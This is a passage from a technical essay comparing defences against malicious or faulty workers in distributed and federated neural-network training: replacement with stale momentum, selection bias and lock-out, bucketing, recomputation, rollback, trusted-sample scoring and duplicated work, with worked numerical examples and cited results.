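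These results probably overstate how much stored gradients or momentum would harm training. Saranraj and colleagues store each device's whole trained model, so averaging in the stored models pulls the new model back towards old ones. A stored gradient may point in a slightly wrong direction, but the update still starts from the current model.

Neither group tested an attacker that exploits the stored entries. For example, a malicious device could put one false update in MIFA's table and then stay away, and the server would reuse that update in every later round.

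Attackers may also be able to make honest updates staler. In asynchronous training, the server takes a step whenever a message arrives. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) points out that a malicious device can flood the server with messages and change the parameters many times while an honest device is still computing. Earlier proofs avoid this problem by assuming that most delays stay below a known limit or that malicious devices send only a limited share of the messages. A server that reuses stored updates in asynchronous training would need to limit how often each device can trigger a step, because a flood can make honest entries out of date even if every message passes the test.

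## Honest gradients that look suspicious

Gradient replacement can harm training even if every worker is honest. A distance test flags unusual gradients, and an honest gradient can be unusual because its batch contains rare examples, because its worker holds different data from the others, or because the training data have suddenly changed.

### Rare batches and selection bias

Suppose a parameter's gradient is 1 in nine batches out of ten and −9 in the tenth. The true mean is 0, so the parameter is at its optimum. Only accepted gradients update the reference, so it settles at 1. A test with a threshold of 3 then flags every tenth batch, and the system applies 1 instead of −9. The applied gradients therefore have a mean of 1, which moves the parameter away from its optimum.

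This error is selection bias. It arises because the gradients that pass the test are not a random sample of the honest ones. If the test flags a share q of the honest gradients, then

selection bias = q × (mean of accepted gradients − mean of flagged gradients)

which in the example is 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1. Dropping the flagged gradients gives the same bias, and replacing them with zeros gives 0.9.

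Lowering the learning rate reduces lag bias but not selection bias. Suppose nine in ten batches have the loss (x + 1)²/2 and the rare remainder have (x − 9)²/2. Training on all batches ends at x = 0, where the common gradient of 1 and the rare gradient of −9 average to zero. If the defence replaces the rare gradients with stale momentum, training ends at x = −1, where the common gradient is zero. A lower learning rate slows training but does not change this endpoint. Compared with x = 0, the average loss rises from 4.5 to 5, and the loss on the rare batches rises from 40.5 to 50.

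Each flagged gradient is further than the threshold τ from the reference, so if they all lie on the same side, the bias is at least about qτ. If they lie equally far on both sides, they cancel and leave no bias. The harm therefore depends on how lopsided the honest gradients are.

SENTINEL's automatic threshold does not correct for this. It targets a false-positive rate of about 1%, but Dolatabadi and colleagues' pseudocode calculates this rate from accepted vectors only. In the example, the verifier would measure a rate of 0% while rejecting 10% of honest gradients. When the measured rate is far below the target, the verifier also narrows the accepted range, so it could reject slightly more honest gradients each time. The optional minimum width would limit this. In the paper's run without attackers, SENTINEL wrongly identified nobody as an attacker and the final loss was almost the same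 as without it, but all the text came from a single web collection.

Rare batches can also get honest workers banned. Under the natural reading of the forgiveness rule, a worker whose vectors fail the test more than about 0.7% of the time collects violations faster than it clears them. At a 10% failure rate, it would reach the limit of five violations after about 50 steps. In SENTINEL, the owner supplies the training text, so a ban removes a computer but no data. However, the remaining workers then receive the same rare batches.

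### Skewed and heavy-tailed gradients

Some evidence suggests that real gradients are lopsided. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 honest clients, trained for 200 rounds with plain averaging, and plotted the clients' gradients from six randomly chosen rounds in two dimensions. A dense group of gradients lay to one side of the average, and other datasets showed the same pattern. The rare-batch example has this shape too, with most gradients at 1 and the mean at 0. However, the plots show differences between clients, not between one worker's batches, and two-dimensional plots cannot measure the size of the bias.

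The attack that Liu and colleagues built on this observation makes the bias worse. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious. The attackers find the 60 honest gradients furthest towards the dense side and place their own vectors among them. A rule that keeps the 80 most tightly grouped vectors then tends to keep those 60 and the 20 malicious ones, and to reject the other 20 honest gradients.

Heavy-tailed noise also produces honest gradients that fail a distance test. In the earlier example with a mean of 1.5, clipping at a distance of 1 left the reference at about 1.41. If the system instead replaces every gradient beyond that distance, it flags 8% of them and the reference settles at about 1.33. The error roughly doubles because replacement discards the part of each large gradient that clipping would keep.

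In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues compared three robust rules on CIFAR-10 under heavy-tailed and light-tailed noise. Accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with heavy tails. For a version of Krum, for example, it was 46.9% instead of 56.5%. Selection bias may explain only part of the gap, since heavy-tailed noise also makes training harder without any filtering. Removing extreme gradients also helped in runs without attackers, where a robust rule largely prevented the sudden collapses in accuracy that occurred with plain averaging.

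One method clips large gradients or momentum and fixes the length of each step. Its proven error bound shrinks to zero if there are no attackers, so heavy tails need not leave a permanent bias, but they do slow training. If the gradients have finite variance, halving the bound on the gradient's length takes 16 times as many steps. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, so that the variance may be infinite, it takes 32 times as many.

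### Workers with unusual data

A worker whose data differ from everyone else's can fail the test at every step. In the worked example, replacing such a worker's gradient with the shared average moved the point where training ended from x = 1 to x = 0, as dropping the gradient would have.

Other robust rules have the same problem. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple case in which about half the workers send +1 and the rest send −1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1, because no worker sends anything in between. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, does the same.

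They then trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 honest workers. Each digit was rarer than the one before it, and in the uneven setting the workers held different digits. Their proposed remedy, bucketing, randomly divides the workers' vectors into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the results for bucketing with groups of two.

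| Rule | Data shared out evenly | Data shared out unevenly | Uneven, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models with low scores learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images must have been similarly unbalanced, since recognising three of ten equally common digits would give an accuracy of only 30%. A model can therefore score 80% while failing to recognise seven of the ten digits. Larger batches do not help, because they reduce the noise within each worker's gradient but not the differences between workers. Centered clipping did as well as plain averaging, probably because its limit was so high that it rarely shortened an honest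 vector.

Bucketing works because the group averages are more alike than the original vectors. If 11 workers send +1 and 9 send −1, the mean is 0.1 but the median is 1. If the workers are paired at random and each pair is averaged, many of the ten averages are 0, and their median is almost always 0.

The drawback is that one malicious vector contaminates its whole group. If five of 25 workers are attackers, pairing can contaminate five of 13 groups, and groups of three can contaminate five of nine, a majority. Each untrusted stage in SENTINEL's main experiments has eight workers, two of them malicious, so random pairing would contaminate two of the four groups six times out of seven.

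*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) identifies another weakness of bucketing. Random groups can contain similar workers, so bucketing cannot guarantee more uniform vectors in any given round, even without attackers. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of those closest to it, leaving out as many of the farthest vectors as there may be attackers. In its experiments, this estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing. But a lone unusual worker still loses its influence. If seven workers send 0, an eighth sends −7 and the rule allows for one attacker, mixing gives seven zeros and one −1. The median is still 0, although the true mean is −0.875.

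No rule of this kind can avoid the problem. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule meeting a standard definition of robustness against a given number of attackers must ignore that many workers when they disagree with the rest. Suppose eight workers use a rule that tolerates three attackers. If five honest workers send 0 and three send 1, the rule must return 0 instead of the average, 0.375, because the three could be attackers. An operator who prepares for more attackers than there are therefore loses honest data without gaining any protection.

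Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no training algorithm can guarantee a permanent error below a constant multiple of δζ²/μ, where δ is the malicious share, ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ, and μ is the loss's minimum curvature. Training longer or collecting more gradients cannot lower this limit, because the server cannot distinguish an unusual honest worker from a malicious one. The exception is a model flexible enough to fit all the workers' data with the same parameters. Their gradients then all approach zero together, and training can converge exactly if the workers' differences stay small relative to the mean gradient.

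An attacker can exploit unusual data without sending anything false. In the paper's mimic attack, every malicious worker copies the same honest worker. The copies are real gradients, so no test that checks one vector at a time can identify them as malicious. With five attackers among 25 workers, accuracy fell to 37% for Krum and 64% for the median, while plain averaging reached 93%. Pairing raised Krum to 53% and the median to 79%.

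A server can also give a suspect worker less weight instead of none. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) separates malicious clients from "unreliable" ones, which are honest but have some low-quality data. An unreliable client might have a poor camera but the only pictures of a rare class, so the server reduces its weight and keeps it in the average. In the worked example, giving the eighth worker half its usual weight would end training at about 0.53, roughly halfway between the results of including and excluding it. A malicious worker classed as unreliable would also get half weight, and the paper acknowledges that the boundary between the two groups is not clear-cut.

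### Accuracy on rare groups

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) measured what happens to rare images when a server uses Krum. One experiment used CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, ten of them taking part in each round. An attacker had pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, and ten honest clients had similar pictures with the correct label. Krum blocked the attacker but also never selected any of the ten honest clients.

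MultiKrum occasionally accepted them, but only when more than one took part in the same round and their gradients were close to each other. If the server chose clients at random, that would happen in about 8% of rounds.

In another experiment, 90 clients had evenly divided data, and one honest client had 588 extra pictures of planes from WOW air, an airline that does not appear in CIFAR-10. Krum rejected this client as too different, and the trained model did poorly on its pictures. Without a defence, the model did better on those pictures, but the attacker planted its false label. This is stronger evidence because, with the rest of the data evenly divided, the extra pictures were the only systematic difference between the honest clients.

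Robust rules can also protect a rare group better than undefended averaging does. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports F1 scores for detecting a minority class, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Under attack, plain averaging scored 0.030 and a robust rule scored 0.393, compared with 0.722 for plain averaging without an attack. These figures do not separate the damage done by the attack from the damage done by discarding honest updates. Under attack, the model trained with plain averaging still had an overall accuracy of 68%, so it would be hard to tell from accuracy alone that it had almost stopped detecting the minority class.

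### Sudden change and lock-out

Suppose the reference is 1, the threshold is 3 and the true gradient suddenly becomes −3 for every worker. All the honest gradients are now at a distance of 4 from the reference, so the test flags them and the system applies 1 instead. The reference never updates because no gradients are accepted, a failure called lock-out. Each step moves the parameter in the wrong direction and raises the loss by about 3η.

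If the loss curves upwards, lock-out reinforces itself, since every wrong step makes the true gradient more negative and moves it further from the reference. A jump in the other direction, to 5, is also at a distance of 4, but it can correct itself because steps along the old average now lower the loss and shrink the gradient. Once the gradient falls below 4, the test accepts it again.

A steady change in the gradient can have the same effect. Once the momentum lags behind the gradient by more than the threshold, the test flags every worker, so the momentum stops updating and the gap keeps growing. With a threshold of 3, this happens when the gradient changes by more than 0.6 per step at β = 0.8, or by more than 0.03 per step at β = 0.99.

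SENTINEL makes more mistakes early in training, when change is fastest. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that starting the checks too early caught attackers but also flagged many honest workers, and the results stabilised only after about 1,000 steps. However, removing the memory was worse. When they compared workers only with the current average during an attack, just 23% of the workers SENTINEL flagged were malicious, and the final loss was 6.25 instead of 3.83.

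### What the majority rule releases

SENTINEL's majority rule handles the basic case of lock-out. When all eight workers' gradients move to −3, the verifier clears the flags and updates the reference with the real gradients. The reference goes from 1 to 0.2 and then to −0.44, which is close enough to −3 for the test to accept their gradients again.

Larger jumps can get every honest worker banned, because the pseudocode counts violations before it clears the flags. At β = 0.8, the distance shrinks by a fifth per step. If it starts at more than about 2.4 times the threshold, it is still too large at the fifth step, when every honest worker reaches five violations and the verifier bans them. For activations, with β = 0.9, a jump of about 1.5 times the threshold is enough. Reversing the violations whenever the majority rule applies would fix this.

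In one published experiment, SENTINEL appears to have banned every worker. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model in which 37.5% of the workers were malicious and sent old activations. SENTINEL caught all of the malicious workers, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were malicious, the same scores it would get by flagging everyone. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that this case needs fewer false positives, but they do not attribute the false positives to the majority rule.

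The rule still blocks an honest change that reaches only a minority of workers. If three of eight workers move to −3 and the other five stay at 1, the true mean is −0.5. With only three flags, the verifier replaces those gradients with 1 and applies a mean of 1, which has the wrong sign. The same happens with four workers at −3, because four flags out of eight are not a majority.

Honest changes cause more trouble when they happen at different times. Suppose eight hospitals train a model together and replace their scanners one after another, ten steps apart. Each hospital's gradients move to −3 when its new scanner arrives. A server following SENTINEL's rules bans each of the first seven hospitals after five steps, before the next one changes, even though all eight make the same honest change. A single flag counts as a majority only when the eighth hospital changes, because no others are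 left. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave shifts that reach workers at different times to future work.

The majority rule also fails in rounds where attackers outnumber the honest workers present. If two of eight workers are malicious and three take part at random, this happens in about 11% of rounds. The attackers could then send any vectors, and the rule would clear their flags and add the vectors to the reference.

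### Other ways out of lock-out

A system can widen its threshold when it flags too many workers. In the lock-out example, increasing the threshold by 10% per step would release the honest gradients after four steps, if the true gradient stayed at −3. The threshold would by then be about 4.4, and the limit on how far a hidden attacker can displace the reference would grow in proportion. With one attacker in eight, that limit rises from 0.43 to 0.63.

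SENTINEL leaves flagged distances out of its threshold calculation, which prevents attackers from deliberately widening the threshold by getting themselves flagged. If it included all distances, attackers making up more than a quarter of the workers could push the 75th percentile, and the threshold with it, as high as they liked. But leaving out flagged distances also means that SENTINEL cannot detect when it is rejecting too many gradients.

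A server could also limit consecutive replacements, for example by replacing a worker's gradient nine times in a row and accepting the tenth. An attacker could then have an arbitrary vector accepted every ten steps, and a value of 1,000 would shift the average of eight workers by 125. Clipping the tenth vector to the threshold would reduce that shift to at most 0.375 from the reference, but honest workers would then need about 20 steps to escape the lock-out. Under SENTINEL's limit of five violations, a worker that keeps failing the test loses its place instead of having its gradient accepted.

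A fresh gradient from a trusted machine gives more reliable evidence. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend that the owner keep at least one trusted worker in every stage, so that training can continue when volunteers leave. If that worker's gradient also fails the test, the change is probably real. Attackers can't directly influence this check, but they could exploit its false alarms. If the trusted worker failed the test by chance in 1% of steps, and the system responded by accepting everyone's gradients, attackers would get about 40 opportunities in 4,000 steps. The system should therefore reset the reference to the trusted gradient alone, preferably averaged over several batches. This still does not help an honest participant with unusual data that the trusted worker lacks. Testing an update by its effect on the loss does not rely on distance, but it also needs suitable data.

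### What an operator could log

The most direct sign of lost signal is the replacement rate for each worker and each source of data. Replacing every gradient from a source that makes up 1% of the batches adds only one percentage point to the overall rate, but the source's own rate makes the problem obvious after a few batches. If honest gradients normally fail 1% of the time, three failures in ten batches would occur by chance in about one of every 9,000 sets of ten. *Attack of the Tails* used a similar count, the number of times the server accepted each client, to show that Krum excluded honest clients.

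Recording the worker and the data source for each flag helps to identify its cause. If flags follow a source as different workers process it, the data are probably unusual, whereas flags that follow a worker across sources more likely come from the worker. This comparison requires the owner to distribute the batches, as in SENTINEL. In federated learning, each worker keeps its own data, so the two explanations are harder to separate. In a pipeline, the log should also record which stage raised the original flag, since one flag near the end leads to replacements at every earlier stage.

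The operator can also record the angle between each flagged gradient and the reference. Gupta and colleagues use a related measure, the angle between a client's recent average gradient and the median, to find attackers that reverse their gradients. The angle alone can't always distinguish a reversed gradient from an honest one, because the honest −9 in the rare-batch example also points directly opposite the reference. Agreement between flagged gradients from different workers on the same source is better evidence that they contain real signal, though colluding attackers could imitate it.

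The operator can estimate how much signal the system loses by keeping a running average of the flagged gradients, subtracting it from the average of the accepted gradients, and multiplying the difference by the fraction flagged. If the flagged gradients are honest, the result is the selection bias. If they are malicious, it is how much of the attack the test blocked. The running average takes one extra vector per link, which must stay separate from the reference so that attackers cannot use it to influence training.

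The loss on the affected data shows whether the missing gradients matter. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that temporary replacements had no visible effect on their training curves, but those curves show average loss. If the loss on 1% of the text rose by 0.5, the average would rise by 0.005. Changing the random seed alone moved SENTINEL's final loss by about 0.004 to 0.008, so the operator would probably not notice the increase.

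A separate test set for each source would reveal this much sooner, particularly if one source stopped improving while the others continued. *Attack of the Tails* summarises such results as the ratio of the lowest client accuracy to the highest, which is 1 when the model serves all clients equally well and 0 when it fails completely on one client's data. The owner should hold the test data if possible, since a malicious client could report a false accuracy to get the threshold loosened.

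## Recomputing, rolling back or testing an update by its effect

Comparing a gradient with an average of old ones shows only whether it is unusual. Recomputing it shows whether it is correct, because a correctly computed gradient comes out the same the second time, even if it came from a rare batch. The server can also test an update by measuring how it changes the loss.

### Recomputing a step after a hardware fault

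*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) uses recomputation against silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong number without raising an error. It cites Google, which had such disruptions every one to two weeks while training Gemini, and Meta, which counted six in a 54-day run.

In training runs of small language models, flipping single bits in the inputs to the chip's matrix multiplications mostly did little harm during the forward pass. During the backward pass, a flip could raise the gradient's length from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, or to infinity.

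The optimiser, AdamW, carries such a fault into later steps. For each parameter it keeps an average m of the gradient, with a decay rate of 0.9, and an average v of the squared gradient, with a decay rate of 0.999. It then moves the parameter by about ηm/√v. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1, so that each step has length η, and one corrupted gradient of 100 arrives. Without clipping, this follows:

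| Steps after the fault | m | √v | Length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 3.32 | 3.29η |
| 10 | 4.45 | 3.30 | 1.35η |
| 50 | 1.05 | 3.24 | 0.32η |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.66 | 0.38η |

The parameter first moves too far, then moves too little for hundreds of steps. If the corrupted gradient is large enough to make v infinite, the parameter stops moving. One run without clipping stalled this way.

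Clipping the whole gradient to a length of 1 prevented the stall, but the loss still rose temporarily after some faults. In a model with 60 million parameters, a typical entry in a gradient of length 1 is about 1/7,700. A corrupted entry that accounts for almost all of that length is still thousands of times too large after clipping, while the uncorrupted entries shrink almost to nothing.

If the gradient's length is infinite, clipping multiplies every finite entry by zero, and AdamW moves the parameters using only old momentum, about 90% as far as in the previous step. This accidentally replaces the gradient with stale momentum for every worker at once. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that the old direction may be out of date, but do not establish how much harm this does.

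Their detector measures the optimiser's steps instead of the gradients. It calculates the root mean square step for each group of parameters and calls the largest of these Rₜ. It flags a step if

|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ/(α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R during warm-up, ΔG is the increase in the gradient's length since the last step, and α = 0.05 sets the sensitivity. If the length rises by 1, R must change by more than 20 times its usual amount to trigger a flag. If the length rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. The detector also flags any gradient whose length is not a finite number.

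But if the length does not rise, the limit is infinite and the formula flags nothing. The detector would therefore miss a reversed gradient, which has the same length as the correct one, and so it suits accidental faults better than deliberate attacks.

After flagging a step, the system repeats it with the same parameters and data. A healthy chip should give the same result. A faulty one will probably give a different result, because the chip schedules its work differently each time. The table gives the loss after 10,000 steps, with faults that occurred about every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

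| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults and recomputation | Seconds per step, without and with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.93 and 3.95 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 11.61 and 11.68 |

Without recomputation, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Detection added about 1% or less to the running time, and repeating every corrupted step at this fault rate would add roughly 3%. But the experimenters switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second attempt always succeeded. They also used a single graphics card, so the results do not cover faults that spread between machines.

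A malicious worker could send the same false gradient twice, so a trusted machine has to do the recomputation. In SENTINEL's grid, that machine would need the stage's current parameters, the activations from the previous stage and the activation gradient from the next one. The verifiers already relay the last two. If the owner keeps one trusted worker in each stage and the verifier flags 1% of the batches from eight honest workers, recomputing those batches adds about 8% to the trusted worker's load. Recomputation would also supply a correct activation, for which SENTINEL has no substitute.

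This works less well if the copies of a stage hold slightly different parameters, as in Pluralis's May 2026 run. An honest worker's result would then differ slightly from the trusted worker's, so the comparison would have to accept small differences, including any introduced by an attacker.

### Rejecting a step and restoring the old state

A server that can't repeat a calculation can still refuse its result. Or (2026), in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, tests each step before keeping it. The server sets aside a probe, a fixed set of 16 examples that it never trains on, and measures the loss on them at the proposed parameters. It accepts the step if

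probe loss after the step − average of earlier accepted probe losses ≤ ε

If the probe loss after a step exceeds its average by more than ε, the method restores the last accepted parameters and optimiser state. For example, with an average of 2.0 and an ε of 0.3, a step that brings the probe loss to 2.2 is accepted, while one that brings it to 5 is rolled back. Restoring the optimiser state is essential because a bad gradient can distort AdamW's moving averages for hundreds of steps.

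This rule also uses an old average, but only of the probe loss, which never enters the model. Lag in that average therefore makes the test looser without making the update less accurate. Suppose the probe loss falls by 0.01 per step and each new loss gets a weight of 0.1 in the average. The average is then 0.09 above the current loss, so a harmful step can raise the loss by up to ε + 0.09 and still pass.

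Or proves that no accepted step can raise the probe loss more than ε above the average. Damage can still build up slowly, because an attacker that raises the loss as far as the test allows also raises the average. With ε = 0.1 and a weight of 0.1, the probe loss can climb by about 2.6 in 250 steps without any rejections.

The paper gives the extra computation only as a formula, the probe's computation divided by that of a training step. Testing less often reduces this extra computation. In the image experiment, with batches of 128, the probe would add about 4% if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. For a model with 600 million parameters, the saved state (the parameters and AdamW's two averages) also takes 7.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.4 for one stored gradient average.

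For the tests, Or trained an image classifier and a small character-level language model for 250 steps with 20 random seeds, and multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps in the middle. With rollback, the loss peaked lower and recovered sooner. The server rarely rejected steps outside the disturbance. The manuscript has not been peer reviewed and shows these results only in graphs.

Rollback is also unusually well suited to this disturbance. With AdamW's common settings, ten gradients at 300 times their normal size would inflate √v enough to keep steps under 2% of their usual length for the rest of the run, once the momentum had faded. This may explain much of the slow recovery without rollback. Clipping gradients to a typical length would have prevented most of it, since multiplying a whole gradient by 300 changes its length but not its direction.

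Rollback has a more basic problem when workers are untrusted, because it rejects the whole step. If one of eight workers sends a destructive gradient, the server also discards the seven honest ones and does not learn which worker sent the bad one. An attacker that does this at every step stops training completely.

An honest but unusual gradient is kept if the combined step passes. But if the run switches from web text to program code and the probe contains only web text, the server may repeatedly reject honest steps. This lock-out is milder than the one replacement can cause, because the parameters stay where they are instead of moving in an outdated direction.

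### Scoring each gradient on a trusted sample

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) tests each worker's gradient separately. The server keeps a small trusted sample, and the average loss on that sample is the trial function. For each gradient, the server calculates how much a step along that gradient alone would lower the trial function. The worker's score is that reduction, or zero if the loss would rise.

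The server then updates each worker's trust, which in the experiments becomes half the old trust plus half the worker's share of the total score. It leaves out every gradient that failed to lower the trial loss in that round, multiplies each remaining gradient by its worker's trust, and takes a step along the sum. Because the new trust depends partly on the old, an honest worker doesn't lose all its influence after one unlucky batch.

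Suppose x = 4, the trial loss is x²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Three honest workers send 4 and five attackers send −4. An honest gradient would take x to 3.6 and lower the loss from 8 to 6.48, so it scores 1.52. An attacker's gradient would take x to 4.4 and raise the loss, so it scores zero. If all eight workers start with a trust of 1/8, each honest worker's trust rises to about 0.23, and x moves to about 3.73. The mean of the eight gradients is −1 and the median is −4, so using either would have moved x in the wrong direction.

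The attackers' majority doesn't help them here, because the scores do not depend on how many workers agree. Molodtsov and colleagues need only one reliably honest participant, which can be the server itself. An earlier version of the paper, *Bant* (2025), gives these accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, with a trusted sample of 500 images:

| Malicious workers | Plain averaging with Adam | Centered clipping | Bant |
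|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 91.7 | 86.4 |
| 50%, sending random gradients | 10.0 | 10.0 | 84.6 |
| 60%, reversing their gradients | 10.0 | 10.2 | 84.6 |
| 70%, sending −0.5 times the honest average | 10.0 | 10.0 | 72.5 |

Bant loses about four percentage points when nobody attacks, but it is the only one of the three that still works when attackers make up half the workers or more. Without an attack, scoring also lengthened a round from 18 to 29 seconds on these images and from 41 to 46 seconds in a test on heart recordings.

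The heart recordings came from five hospitals, and the trusted sample was 100 recordings from a separate public dataset. With 60% of the hospitals sending random gradients, Bant's F1 score for detecting atrial fibrillation was 0.81, compared with 0.16 for centered clipping. The trusted sample therefore does not have to come from the participants, provided it is similar enough to their data.

The method's main weakness is how similar the trial sample has to be to the training data. The convergence bound includes an error that longer training does not reduce, though it shrinks roughly as 1/N for a sample of N examples. Another such error depends on how much the honest workers' data differ. In practice, Bant trained stably with a sample of only 100 images, but AutoBant, a variant that searches for the combination of gradients with the lowest trial loss, failed completely with the same number.

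A larger sample does not help if it leaves out the same kind of data. In the worked example, seven workers' data pull x towards 0 and the eighth's pull it towards 8. If the sample resembles the seven workers' data, the eighth worker's gradient raises the trial loss when x is at or slightly above 0. The server then excludes that gradient and training ends at 0, as with replacement by the shared average. If the sample represents all eight workers equally, the trial loss is lowest at x = 1. At x = 0.5, the eighth worker's gradient lowers the trial loss if the learning rate is small, so the server keeps it and training ends close to 1.

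Attackers can exploit the same gap. Suppose one parameter affects the model's output only on pictures of a rare aircraft, and the sample contains no such pictures. An attacker can send a useful gradient for every other parameter and any value for that one without lowering the update's score.

Both loss-based tests are also hard to use in a pipeline. In SENTINEL's main experiments, measuring the loss requires running all 16 stages, 14 of which are on untrusted machines. An attacker could recognise a fixed probe from its recurring activations and behave honestly only on those batches. Scoring all 112 workers in the untrusted stages separately would take 112 passes through the model at every step.

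### Giving every task to two workers

Recomputing only flagged work misses any attack that passes the test. A system can catch these attacks by giving every task to two workers and comparing their results, which Dolatabadi and colleagues say guarantees detection.

Duplicating the work halves throughput, so its value depends on how much damage remains when using SENTINEL, which needs less computation. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, three of every eight workers mounted a mixture of attacks, and SENTINEL identified the malicious workers with an F1 score of 89.5%. The final loss was 3.784, compared with 3.778 without an attack. Duplication would therefore have prevented an increase of only about 0.006, no larger than the effect of changing the random seed. It would be more useful against reversed activation gradients, which SENTINEL missed entirely in another test.

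The guarantee also assumes that two malicious workers do not agree on the same false answer. If three of eight workers are malicious and the system forms pairs at random, a given pair has about an 11% chance of containing two malicious workers. When the two results differ, the comparison does not show which one is wrong, so the system needs a third calculation, ideally on a trusted machine. Like recomputation, duplication cannot reveal poisoned training data.

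### When replacement is still the practical choice

| Response | Extra computation | Trust required | Delay | Honest outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with stale momentum | Very little | Verifiers and an honest majority | None beyond the test | Lost |
| Recompute flagged work | One repeat per flag | A machine with the same inputs and parameters | One repeat | Kept |
| Duplicate all work | As much again | One honest worker in each pair, and a way to settle disputes | Until the slower worker finishes | Kept |
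| Roll back | One probe per step | The probe and the machines that run it | The probe, plus a lost step after each rejection | Kept if the combined step passes |
| Score on a sample | One evaluation per worker | The sample and the machines that run it | All the evaluations | Kept if it lowers the trial loss |

Recomputing flagged work is the best of these options wherever a trusted machine can do it in time. It gives the correct vector and keeps outliers from honest workers, and the computation it needs grows only with the number of flags. In data parallelism, a server that cannot recompute can drop the suspect gradient, which avoids the lag bias. If more than half of the workers may be malicious, scoring updates on a sample is better, provided the sample covers the data that matter.

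That leaves pipelines in which an earlier stage is waiting for an activation gradient and no trusted machine can produce it quickly. SENTINEL's verifiers cannot do so because they have no graphics card and do not hold the stage's parameters. Substituting stale momentum lets the batch continue at once, although substituting zeros would too.

An owner with a little trusted computing power could also replace a flagged vector immediately and recompute it later. The verifier would send the substitute and save the flagged vector, its inputs and the stage's parameters at that step. A trusted machine could then repeat the calculation when it was free, and the owner would cancel the violation if the results matched. The batch's gradient would still be lost, but an honest worker would not be banned for having unusual data.
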